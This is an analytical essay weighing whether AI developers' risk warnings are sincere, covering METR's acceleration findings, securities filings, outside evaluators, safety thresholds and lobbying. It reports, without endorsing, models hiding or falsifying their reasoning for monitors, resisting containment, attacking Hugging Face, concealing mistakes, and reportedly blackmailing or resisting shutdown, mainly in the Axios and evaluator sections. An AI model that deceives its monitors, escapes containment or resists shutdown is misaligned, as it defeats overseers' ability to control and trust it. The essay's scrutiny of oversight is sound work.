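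In informal polls by METR, Anthropic's staff gave a much larger figure for their own work, saying on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, argues that the two figures are compatible. (Ajeya Cotra works at METR but had no part in the study.) Progress comes from more computing power as well as better algorithms, so for overall progress to double without extra computing power, algorithms would have to improve perhaps two to three times as fast. Finding better algorithms takes both experiments and labour. If the two matter about equally, the speed-up in labour has to be roughly the square of the speed-up in algorithms, or four to nine times. It has to be larger still once researchers have used up the easy ideas, so Cotra's rough guess is ten. The polls are loose evidence, but they do not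 show staff exaggerating wildly.

Readers cannot check most of the inside evidence. METR writes in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic "redacted a majority of the evidence we found most informative". Anthropic said it was removing confidential information that could help other developers go faster. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to verify, and said that many of its conclusions matched his own.

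Anthropic's explanation for the redactions is weak evidence of sincerity, because a company with something to hide would give the same one. Its choice of what to redact is stronger evidence. Anthropic published a worrying conclusion and removed the reasons for it, while a company censoring a report to look safe would more likely have removed the conclusion. The redactions still leave a serious gap. Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that they cover the analysis of bottlenecks, which might have shown whether the acceleration is likely to continue.

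Anthropic also has a short track record with these reports. METR (2026) reviewed the February edition, in which the company rated the risk from automated research as very low. METR accepted that rating because of later evidence, but said it would probably have disagreed based on the report alone. Anthropic had relied on a small staff survey and counted one missing answer as a negative one, which presumably made the model look less capable. The mistake is minor, but together with August's "not yet" it suggests a slight bias towards reassurance, of the kind motivated reasoning would produce in sincere people.

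Other parts of the August report suggest the opposite. Anthropic raised its rating of the risk from misaligned models from "very low" to "low". It also disclosed that a gap in one of its safeguards against chemical and biological misuse had gone unnoticed for eleven months, according to the blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). Anthropic had the right to veto or redact the review of the misalignment section that Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) wrote for METR, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, but did neither.

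### What staff told Axios

On 24 November, Axios reported that many employees of Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believed that their companies' strongest unreleased models could be released safely (Mills, 2026). *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* cites more than two dozen people familiar with the internal debates. They said that the models were difficult or impossible to contain in internal tests, and that the most advanced ones sometimes hid their reasoning or wrote a misleading version of it for the people monitoring them. Some of the sources thought the problem could be fixed, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models.

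Two dozen people is a small share of the staff at two companies of this size, even if it is a lot of sources for a news story. "Many employees" could mean a tenth of the staff or most of them. The sources were unnamed, some of those who described the debates worked outside the companies, and alarmed people have more reason to call a reporter than others do. Colleagues who have been arguing over the same test results are also not independent witnesses, so by Goldman's reasoning the twentieth adds little to the first few unless that person saw something different.

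Anyone at these companies who owns shares in them would lose money if the models stayed locked up, and anyone who leaks risks their job. That makes it fairly believable that their fears are sincere. Outsiders can also check the claim that the unreleased models are far stronger than the public ones. It is sound, because both companies have published mathematics that those models helped to produce, including a proof of the Riemann hypothesis from Anthropic. But outsiders have to take on trust the claim that nobody can contain the models. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) had recommended legal protection for whistleblowers and outside evaluators for this sort of reason, describing the industry as systematically opaque in key areas.

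Neither company denied the report in the replies Axios printed. OpenAI said it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic said that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe", that it might slow down or hold back even at a cost, and that it had delayed part of the training of a recent model to improve security. In these replies, both companies conceded the general worry but did not say whether any existing model had defeated its controls.

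The companies' leaders had said similar things in public. In September, Anthropic's alignment lead wrote that the speed of development was "quickly becoming too fast for us to keep safe". Mowshowitz argues that METR's findings fit what people with inside information had already been saying openly, that the situation was grim. So there is little sign that the companies' private beliefs about the general danger differ from their public statements, in sharp contrast to the tobacco files. The staff's complaint is narrower. Several employees told Axios that executives had lost touch with how severe the risks were, and said they feared the companies would choose profit over safety.

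### Opinions in a securities filing

A company that sells shares to the public in the United States has to file a registration statement, usually on Form S-1, and investors can sue if it is misleading. Anthropic published its S-1 on 26 October. A developer that misrepresents its opinion about risk in an S-1 can face a legal penalty that it did not face for a blog post or an interview.

The leading case is *Omnicare v. Laborers District Council Construction Industry Pension Fund*, which the Supreme Court decided in 2015. Omnicare, which supplied drugs to nursing homes, had written in a registration statement that it believed its contracts were legal. The federal government later accused it of taking kickbacks from drug makers, and pension funds that had bought its shares sued. The Court held that an honest opinion is not a false statement merely because it turns out to be wrong. An opinion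 can still create liability in these situations:

- The company did not actually hold the opinion.
- The opinion contained a supporting fact that was untrue.
- The company left out facts about what it knew, or how it had reached the opinion, and without them a reasonable investor would be misled.

The last of these can apply even to a sincere opinion. In the Court's example, a company says it believes its conduct is lawful, but it has never consulted a lawyer or knows that the federal government disagrees. The company may believe what it says and still mislead investors, who assume that the opinion has some basis. But investors do not expect every known fact to support an opinion. If one junior lawyer had doubts and six senior colleagues did not, the company need not disclose the junior lawyer's doubts.

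*Omnicare* is a useful test even for statements it does not govern. Anthropic's August report was not a registration statement, but its "not yet by a factor of 2" would pass the first part of the test, on sincere belief, because the company's central estimate was below two. The third part, on omissions, is harder to pass because the omitted doubt was the company's own written view that it might well have exceeded the figure, rather than a junior employee's dissent. OpenAI's two emails are closer to the case's example of the junior lawyer, unless the employees were the people best placed to judge the monitoring.

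Anthropic had to be more careful in the S-1. Its safety policy sets a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI". Cotra explains that the company meets this threshold if it observes or expects progress at twice the fastest rate it had sustained before AI contributed much, and AI is plausibly the cause. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Anthropic amended the S-1 on 2 November to add text on AI safety. That week Cotra quoted the S-1 as saying that the company "may imminently meet" the threshold, and judged from METR's report that it already had.

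A company can mislead investors by describing something as a possibility when it has already happened. In 2023 the federal appeals court for the Ninth Circuit let shareholders sue Facebook for warning that someone might misuse its users' data when, they alleged, the company knew that Cambridge Analytica had already done so. In a further amendment on 10 November, Anthropic said it had met the threshold, based on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models rather than what it had observed in current ones. The company had moved from "not yet" to "may imminently" to "met" within three months. The research may have sped up in that time, and METR's scrutiny probably played a part, but lawyers also had much more reason to check the November wording than the August wording.

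The law encourages companies to warn about risks. Securities rules require a company to list the main risks of buying its shares, and investors who lose money then find it harder to claim they weren't warned. Investors rarely sue because a disclosed risk failed to materialise. Courts may also dismiss a complaint about an optimistic forecast if specific warnings accompanied it. Congress gave companies further protection for forecasts in 1995 but excluded initial public offerings, which gave Anthropic even more reason to warn broadly.

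Anthropic warned in its S-1 filing that its models could blackmail people, resist being shut down or create "existential risks", according to The Register, as quoted in Tsai's *Anthropic S-1* (2026). 虎嗅网's *Anthropic递交338页S-1招股书 拟纳斯达克上市冲刺美国AI第一股* (2026) counts nine safety risks in the 338-page document, six of them about AI itself, including self-improvement. Executives who thought extinction absurdly unlikely might have approved the same list, so these warnings are very weak evidence of what Anthropic's executives believe. A reassurance in the same filing would deserve more weight, because a false one could be expensive.

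Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thinks the filing plays down the danger of AI. On this reading, Anthropic mentions existential risk only briefly and in the passive voice, treats AI alignment as a mostly routine problem, and tries to sound like a normal company. It also presents self-improving AI as its core business plan and says it will lose to its rivals without such AI. If Mowshowitz is right, Anthropic told investors less about the danger than it had told the public.

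### Are the warnings marketing?

Kayser-Bril (2026) shares Huang and Ng's suspicion of AI companies that warn of danger, and makes the fullest case for it in *How "existential risk" became the AI industry's most successful strategy*, written for the campaign group AlgorithmWatch. Tobacco companies answered evidence of harm by asking for more research. Kayser-Bril argues that AI companies have a more effective tactic, which is to talk so much about a future catastrophe that politicians neglect the discrimination, false information and deepfakes that AI is already producing. These warnings also flatter the companies, since only they can claim to know how to control such powerful machines.

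Much of Kayser-Bril's evidence concerns timing. American and European policy documents from 2016 and 2021 did not list societal collapse among AI's risks. In March 2023, while the European Union was negotiating its AI Act, some technology executives, including Elon Musk, signed an open letter calling for a pause in training the most powerful AI models, but none of them paused. In May, the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic signed a statement about the risk of extinction from AI. In September, the president of the European Commission repeated its words and, moments later, praised the voluntary rules that AI companies had helped to design. She later pushed to weaken much of the Act.

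Musk signed the March letter calling for a pause and then announced his own AI company that July, which is good evidence against Musk's sincerity. It is weaker evidence against OpenAI and Anthropic, whose chief executives did not sign the letter. They did sign the May statement, but so did hundreds of academics, and a nonprofit, the Center for AI Safety, had organised it. The sequence of events in Brussels shows that the warnings were useful to the industry, but not that anyone made them for that purpose. Kayser-Bril doubts there was a secret plan and thinks it more likely that executives noticed how well the story worked and kept telling it.

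Saeri and colleagues found that the listed developers' own documents discussed discrimination more than catastrophe. If these companies were using catastrophe to distract people from present harms, we would expect the opposite. This is some evidence that the industry as a whole is not doing so, but it doesn't rule out that OpenAI or Anthropic are, since neither was in the sample.

Some evidence counts against the claim that danger sells the product. A company that frightened people to impress investors should have been most frightening in its S-1, but Mowshowitz found the S-1 unusually mild. Some of the disclosures are also poor advertising. A model that can break into another company's computers sounds powerful, but few customers want one that invents data and hides its mistakes. And in August, when Anthropic could have boasted that AI had doubled the speed of its research, it said the opposite.

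A developer may still gain from sounding worried about AI in general and calm about its own models, because it can then look responsible while releasing them. Both companies' statements fit that pattern in places, including Anthropic's "not yet". Safety is also part of Anthropic's brand, so its executives would have reason to keep warning about AI even if they privately changed their minds. If the test is whether speakers would give the same warning without believing it, some of the warnings are probably reputation-driven, including some that the speakers do believe.

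Statements that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, made before the company existed are better evidence of sincerity. In February 2015, ten months before its founding, he wrote on his blog that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. That May he wrote privately to Musk that almost certainly no one could stop humanity from developing AI, and suggested that someone other than Google should therefore do it first. The email became public years later through Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. It is imperfect evidence because Altman was seeking support from a rich man who already feared AI, but in 2015 he had no model to advertise and no AI Act to weaken.

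Executives' private messages from the past few years would settle the matter. A message calling the danger exaggerated but useful would support the charge of insincerity, as the Brown & Williamson paper on doubt supported the charge against tobacco companies. Nobody seems to have published one, though few outsiders have been able to look. In *The AI warnings are coming from inside the lab* (2026), Casey Newton of Platformer calls the AI laboratories "lousy messengers" on safety but says it would be foolish to ignore them. The incident reports and METR's measurements are the strongest reason to agree, because a model did attack Hugging Face, whatever its makers hoped to gain by talking about it.

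## What AI developers stake on their own claims

Without executives' private messages, the best evidence of what AI developers believe is conduct that would hurt them if their reassurances were false. A developer can accept legal responsibility for disasters, let outsiders inspect its models, promise to stop at a stated limit or support laws that would bind it, and its staff can risk their own money. Most of these commitments carry less risk than they appear to.

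### Liability for a disaster

A company that is sure its product can't cause a catastrophe has little reason to seek protection from lawsuits over one. In spring 2026 OpenAI backed an Illinois bill, SB 3444, that would have given AI developers such protection. According to PPC Land, a marketing news site, the bill covered events that killed or seriously injured at least 100 people or did at least $1 billion of property damage. *OpenAI is backing a state bill to shield AI companies from lawsuits* (Tolomia, 2026) explains that a company would lose the protection if it caused the harm intentionally or recklessly, or if it failed to publish safety and transparency reports, but not if it had merely been careless.

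Suppose a developer faces $100 billion in damages if its model causes a disaster (an invented figure). If it puts the chance at one in 10 million a year, a shield from that liability saves it an average of $10,000 a year, too little to justify lobbying for it. At one in 1,000, the shield is worth $100 million a year. OpenAI's support for the bill is therefore some evidence that the company does not think the risk is negligible, but it already says so publicly.

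A developer could sincerely believe its models are safe and still fear juries, since Dow Corning went bankrupt after lawsuits over a disease that its implants do not seem to cause. The bill is therefore weak evidence of bad faith, and better evidence that OpenAI did not want to bear the full cost of its own mistakes.

Anthropic supported a separate bill, SB 3261, according to Fortune (2026). It would have required developers to publish safety plans and to report incidents that could kill or seriously injure 50 or more people. It would also have made them liable if a model caused a child's death, injury or severe emotional distress. By supporting it, Anthropic accepted the risk of more liability than it would have by supporting a liability shield, but the new liability covered harm to children, not catastrophes. Experts told Fortune that OpenAI's preferred bill was unlikely to pass.

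In 2024, AI companies divided over California's SB 1047, which the governor eventually vetoed. The bill would have let the state sue the developer of a very large model that caused a catastrophe after breaking the bill's safety rules. OpenAI and Meta opposed it, and OpenAI argued that Congress should set the rules. Anthropic first asked for changes, including limits on the state's power to act before any harm occurred, then wrote that the amended bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. Elon Musk, who owned a competing AI company, supported the bill.

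A developer's willingness to accept liability can't show what it believes about the risk of extinction, because nobody would be left to sue. It is weak evidence even about disasters that people would survive, because a company can lose no more than it owns. If a developer worth $500 billion causes $5 trillion of damage, other people bear at least nine-tenths of the loss.

Insurers put their own money behind an estimate of risk, and they have no AI model to defend. In November 2025 the Financial Times reported that AIG, Great American and W.R. Berkley had asked American regulators for permission to exclude AI-related claims from their policies. AIG said it had no plans to use its exclusions yet. In January 2026 Verisk, which drafts standard wording for American insurers, began offering them optional clauses that exclude generative AI from general liability policies. Specialist firms sell cover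 for narrower failures, such as a chatbot that gives customers wrong information, but nobody seems to have published a price for insuring a leading developer against a catastrophe.

An insurer may exclude a disaster it considers unlikely because it has no past claims from which to set a price, or because it fears that one faulty model will produce thousands of claims on the same day. The exclusions are therefore evidence against confident statements that the risk is close to zero, but they do little to support a high estimate. Insurers can also badly underestimate a risk, as AIG did when Joseph Cassano's division sold protection on mortgage securities.

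### Outsiders in the building

A developer with something to hide takes a risk by letting examiners in, provided that they can look where they like and publish what they find. In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to giving outside evaluators ongoing, "employee-like access". Sam Altman made the same pledge for OpenAI on 12 September, but the two companies then agreed to quite different terms.

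Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (15 October 2026) announced that a team from METR had started work. Six METR employees received company laptops, desks and roughly the same access to internal tools as Anthropic's own risk assessors. Anthropic does not pay METR for this, according to IT之家's *应对AI风险，Anthropic向外部AI监督机构开放类员工访问权限* (2026), a Chinese technology report, and METR takes no donations from AI companies or their staff.

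METR publishes its own findings, and Anthropic cannot veto them. Anthropic can require METR to remove information in categories they agreed on in advance, such as customer data, legally privileged material and details of how its models are built. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) adds that Anthropic decides what falls into those categories. According to Сизов's *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (2026), METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction is justified, as long as it doesn't reveal the redacted information.

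OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with four assessors on 16 November. Apollo Research, which studies whether models secretly work against their developers, has the longest published list of terms. Its *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) says that six of its people will spend four months inside OpenAI, looking for attempts by models to undermine their own controls or those of their successors. Transluce, a nonprofit research laboratory, will spend six weeks judging whether OpenAI's own tests catch deception and cheating, according to its *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.

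| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who publishes | METR, with no company veto | Apollo, in two reports | Transluce, but nothing about internal-only models |
| Who can redact | Anthropic can require it, within set categories | OpenAI can request it, but not just because a finding is unfavourable | OpenAI can request it for any non-public information |
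| Who can delay | No right to delay reported | OpenAI can ask for a delay | OpenAI can ask for a delay, and sees the report first |
| Can the assessor say that redactions mattered? | Yes | Yes | Yes |

METR will also work at OpenAI, where it will look for misaligned behaviour in the company's largest reinforcement learning run so far. (Reinforcement learning trains a model by rewarding it for successful attempts at a task.) METR can set its own priorities within that run. The fourth assessor, Goodfire, studies the inner workings of AI models and will report mainly to OpenAI's own researchers, though it plans to publish some of its findings. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) thinks this looks a lot like contract work. He also cites a report that Goodfire had turned down OpenAI's offer to buy it for more than $5 billion, which is some evidence that Goodfire values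 its independence.

Transluce itself says that its access is "not comparable" to an employee's. Researchers told NPR that the whole programme falls short of Altman's pledge (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety group Nightingale, pointed out that none of the assessors can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages and that only two seem free to talk to employees. Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation with an employee who contacts it without having been approved by OpenAI in advance. It can publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. Apollo can say publicly when OpenAI refuses to confirm something.

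OpenAI told NPR that nobody has yet set standards for this kind of work and that it expects to deepen the relationships. That is plausible for a programme a few weeks old, and a company that has just suffered security failures has good reason to be careful about whom it lets in. The ban on Transluce publishing results about internal-only models is harder to explain as caution, because it covers the strongest unreleased models, which employees told Axios in November were the ones nobody could contain. Transluce can still give its full findings to the safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, so somebody outside management will see them.

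A developer would risk little by letting outsiders test only its finished models, even if it expected to find trouble elsewhere. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that such tests could not have caught the Hugging Face attack, because the problem arose much earlier in development. A model may also behave better when it recognises a test.

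Of the two sets of terms, Anthropic's require the developer to give up more, and Anthropic has already lost something under them, because METR used its access to publish the finding that AI was greatly speeding up Anthropic's research. METR could freely share its main conclusions about risk, and it described the important redactions in a table, though some were hard to describe without revealing what was redacted. This is an improvement on METR's earlier *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, for which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI approved what non-public information METR could disclose.

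On 27 November Liam Byrne, who chairs the British House of Commons committee on business and science, wrote to Anthropic about the redactions. Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland replied (White, 2026), refusing to give the committee the full report or the missing information and again citing commercial sensitivity and the risk of helping other developers. The fear of helping rivals is a good reason not to publish the evidence but a weaker one not to show it to a few legislators in confidence, though Anthropic may have worried about leaks.

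A month before Anthropic announced its terms, Gyges (2026) argued unequivocally in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not. METR has acknowledged that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a shared research centre that hosts some of those employees. An accountant with such ties might have to withdraw from an audit. Anthropic can also revoke METR's access at any time, whereas a bank can't dismiss its examiners.

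These objections count more against METR as a regulator than against its presence as a signal. If Anthropic ended the arrangement just before a critical report, people would notice, so inviting METR is risky for a company with a great deal to hide. Anthropic also had another reason to invite METR, because it was preparing to sell shares and IT之家 reports that it devoted much of its investor presentation to safety.

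### Limits that move

AI developers' safety policies list capabilities that would require stronger safeguards, so they resemble DuPont's promise to stop making CFCs if reputable evidence of harm appeared. These thresholds commit a company to a sacrifice only if it keeps them when they become inconvenient.

Anthropic acted on one of its own claims in May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4 with stricter protections against theft and against misuse for biological weapons because it could no longer rule out that the model needed them. It deserves credit for not waiting for proof. But eight days earlier, it had narrowed the security standard for such models, which no longer had to cover some kinds of theft by insiders. The original standard may have been impractical, but outsiders would find that easier to believe if Anthropic had changed it a year before needing to meet it.

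Anthropic made a bigger change in February 2026, when it dropped its 2023 promise not to train more powerful models unless adequate safety measures were in place, Time magazine reported. According to Time, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, said that stopping alone would help nobody if competitors were racing ahead. Under the new policy, Anthropic would consider a delay if it was leading the race and thought the risk of catastrophe was significant. So when it reached its threshold for AI-accelerated research in November, it had no general promise to stop.

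Kaplan's reason is serious, because a careful company that stops may let a careless one take the lead. But Anthropic already faced an obvious danger of losing to competitors when it made the promise in 2023. Either it had not expected the promise to constrain it so soon, or it had come to care more about staying ahead. OpenAI had added a similar exception to its own policy in April 2025, saying it might relax its requirements if a rival released a high-risk model without comparable safeguards. It promised to announce any such change publicly.

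A limit binding all companies would address the objection about rivals. On 30 November 2026, according to The Next Web, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed that laboratories agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. The limits would change over time, and a laboratory would have to show that its safeguards were adequate before passing each one. Altman and Brockman said they would rather never build superintelligence than surrender human control.

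They suggested measuring progress by perplexity, an idea from OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. Perplexity measures how badly real text surprises a model. If the model gives probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on to the n words that actually come next, then

perplexity = (p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ)^(−1/n).

A model that gave three successive words probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8 would have a perplexity of 4, as if it had been choosing among four equally likely words each time. Better models have lower perplexity, so a limit would be a score that laboratories agreed not to go below without adequate safeguards.

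Kaplan replied four days later, in Anthropic's *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He published Anthropic's figures and offered to collaborate, but argued that perplexity misses much of a model's capability, is easy to game, and would push laboratories towards more reinforcement learning. The last point follows from the formula, because reinforcement learning can make a model much better at breaking into computers without making it better at predicting the next word of a newspaper article, so the added ability might not count against the limit. Kaplan works for OpenAI's rival, but anyone with a set of models can check this argument.

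The proposal costs OpenAI little until others accept it. Suppose, using invented figures, that stopping at a limit would cost a developer $10 billion in lost business, and that it sees a one in ten chance that its rivals will agree to stop too. Promising to stop only if they do has an expected cost of $1 billion, or less if a general halt also protects the developer from competition. Promising to stop regardless would cost the full $10 billion, and someone who privately thought the danger absurd would be much less likely to do it. OpenAI has at least published the perplexity of its models over time, which Mowshowitz calls an excellent sign. Outsiders now have a baseline for judging any limit it accepts.

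### Lobbying and campaign money

A developer risks little by supporting regulation in general, so its position on a particular bill is more informative. In May 2023 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told a Senate committee that the government should license the most powerful AI models. The following month Time reported that OpenAI had lobbied the European Union to weaken parts of its AI Act. In May 2025 Altman told the Senate that requiring government approval before releasing powerful AI would be "disastrous". He may have changed his mind, and someone can support licensing while objecting to a particular European draft, but OpenAI's support weakened each time the rules became more concrete.

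Anthropic endorsed California's SB 53 in September 2025, before it became law. The law requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents. By Anthropic's own account, it formalized practices that leading laboratories already followed, so Anthropic would have to change little to comply. Andrew Ng's suspicion that such rules "pull up the ladder" behind the big companies can't be dismissed, though the law applies mainly to companies that are already large.

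A stricter law would cost Anthropic more. White told Byrne that Amodei had just proposed five principles for AI legislation, including a speed limit on AI that improves itself. If Mowshowitz is right that Anthropic presents self-improving AI to investors as its core business plan, a real speed limit would hurt its business. But the limit would also hurt every competitor, and Anthropic would lose nothing if Congress ignored the proposal.

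Campaign donations are a better signal than testimony because donors give up money they could have used elsewhere. Leading the Future, a political fund, launched in August 2025 with more than $100 million in commitments. Its donors include Brockman, his wife and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz. The fund opposes state AI laws that it considers burdensome and says it wants one national set of rules. Its first announced target was Alex Bores, a New York legislator who had sponsored the state's RAISE Act, which requires large developers to publish safety plans and report incidents. In February 2026, Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, a group that supports candidates who favour AI safeguards. Meta set up its own political funds to back industry-friendly candidates.

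Brockman helped pay for a campaign against the author of a safety law, and a year later proposed that laboratories limit their own models. These actions are consistent if he thinks the danger is real but state laws are the wrong remedy. The autumn's incidents may also have changed his mind. Donating to candidates who would write an agreed limit into national law would be good evidence that he meant the proposal.

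Meta's spending fits Mark Zuckerberg's public complaints about "doom", but it would fit just as well if he were privately terrified and wanted no interference. Anthropic's donation is somewhat better evidence of what the company believes, because a company that thought its own warnings were nonsense would be paying to bring regulation on itself. But $20 million is a small sum for a company that expects investors to value it at more than $2 trillion, and the donation also gives it a reputation for responsibility.

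### Equity, share sales and bunkers

The best-documented personal sacrifice in AI is Daniel Kokotajlo's. When he left OpenAI in 2024, the company asked him to sign an agreement never to criticise it. He refused, although he understood that he would lose his vested shares. The New York Times valued the shares at about $1.7 million, and Kokotajlo said they made up around 85% of his family's wealth. After Vox reported on the agreements that May, OpenAI apologised, said it would not take back anyone's vested shares and released former employees from the promise not to criticise it.

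He ultimately kept the shares, but he expected to lose them when he made his choice. Few people would give up most of their savings for the right to voice a fear they did not have. Sincere alarm is the simpler explanation, though he might have guessed that OpenAI would back down, or objected to the contract on principle. Like the bankers' second homes, his choice is good evidence of what he believed but very little evidence that he was right.

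Executives' share sales are much less informative. Jensen Huang sold about $1 billion of Nvidia shares in 2025, under a plan he adopted in March. Such plans fix the terms of sales in advance so that executives can't trade on inside news. He kept a stake worth well over $100 billion, and anyone with that much money in one company has reason to sell some of it.

A large, sudden sale of shares by an AI executive would be better evidence that the executive thought the shares were overpriced than that he or she feared extinction. Bankers who foresaw the housing crash could have sold their homes and kept the money, but someone who expected AI to kill everyone would have no time afterward to spend it. AI shares might also keep rising until the end.

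Preparations for disaster attract more attention. In 2016 Altman told The New Yorker that he had guns, gold, antibiotics, gas masks and land in Big Sur, on the Californian coast, that he could fly to. His worries included a lethal engineered virus and nuclear war as well as AI. In 2023 Wired reported that Zuckerberg was building a compound in Hawaii with an underground shelter, and that the land and construction would cost about $270 million in total. Zuckerberg has since described the shelter as more like a basement.

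For people this rich, such precautions are cheap. The whole Hawaiian compound would cost about 0.14% of a $200 billion fortune. A household with $200,000 in savings would spend the same share on $270 worth of torches, bottled water and tinned food, and few people would take that as proof that it expected the end of the world. Most of the compound is also just a very large holiday home. A billionaire might build an underground shelter even if they thought it had only a one in a thousand chance of ever being useful.

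A shelter is even weaker evidence about AI in particular, because it protects against storms, riots and epidemics far better than against a hostile superintelligence. In 2023, when The Wall Street Journal's Joanna Stern asked Altman about a bunker, he said he had some structures, but that none of them would help if AI went badly wrong.
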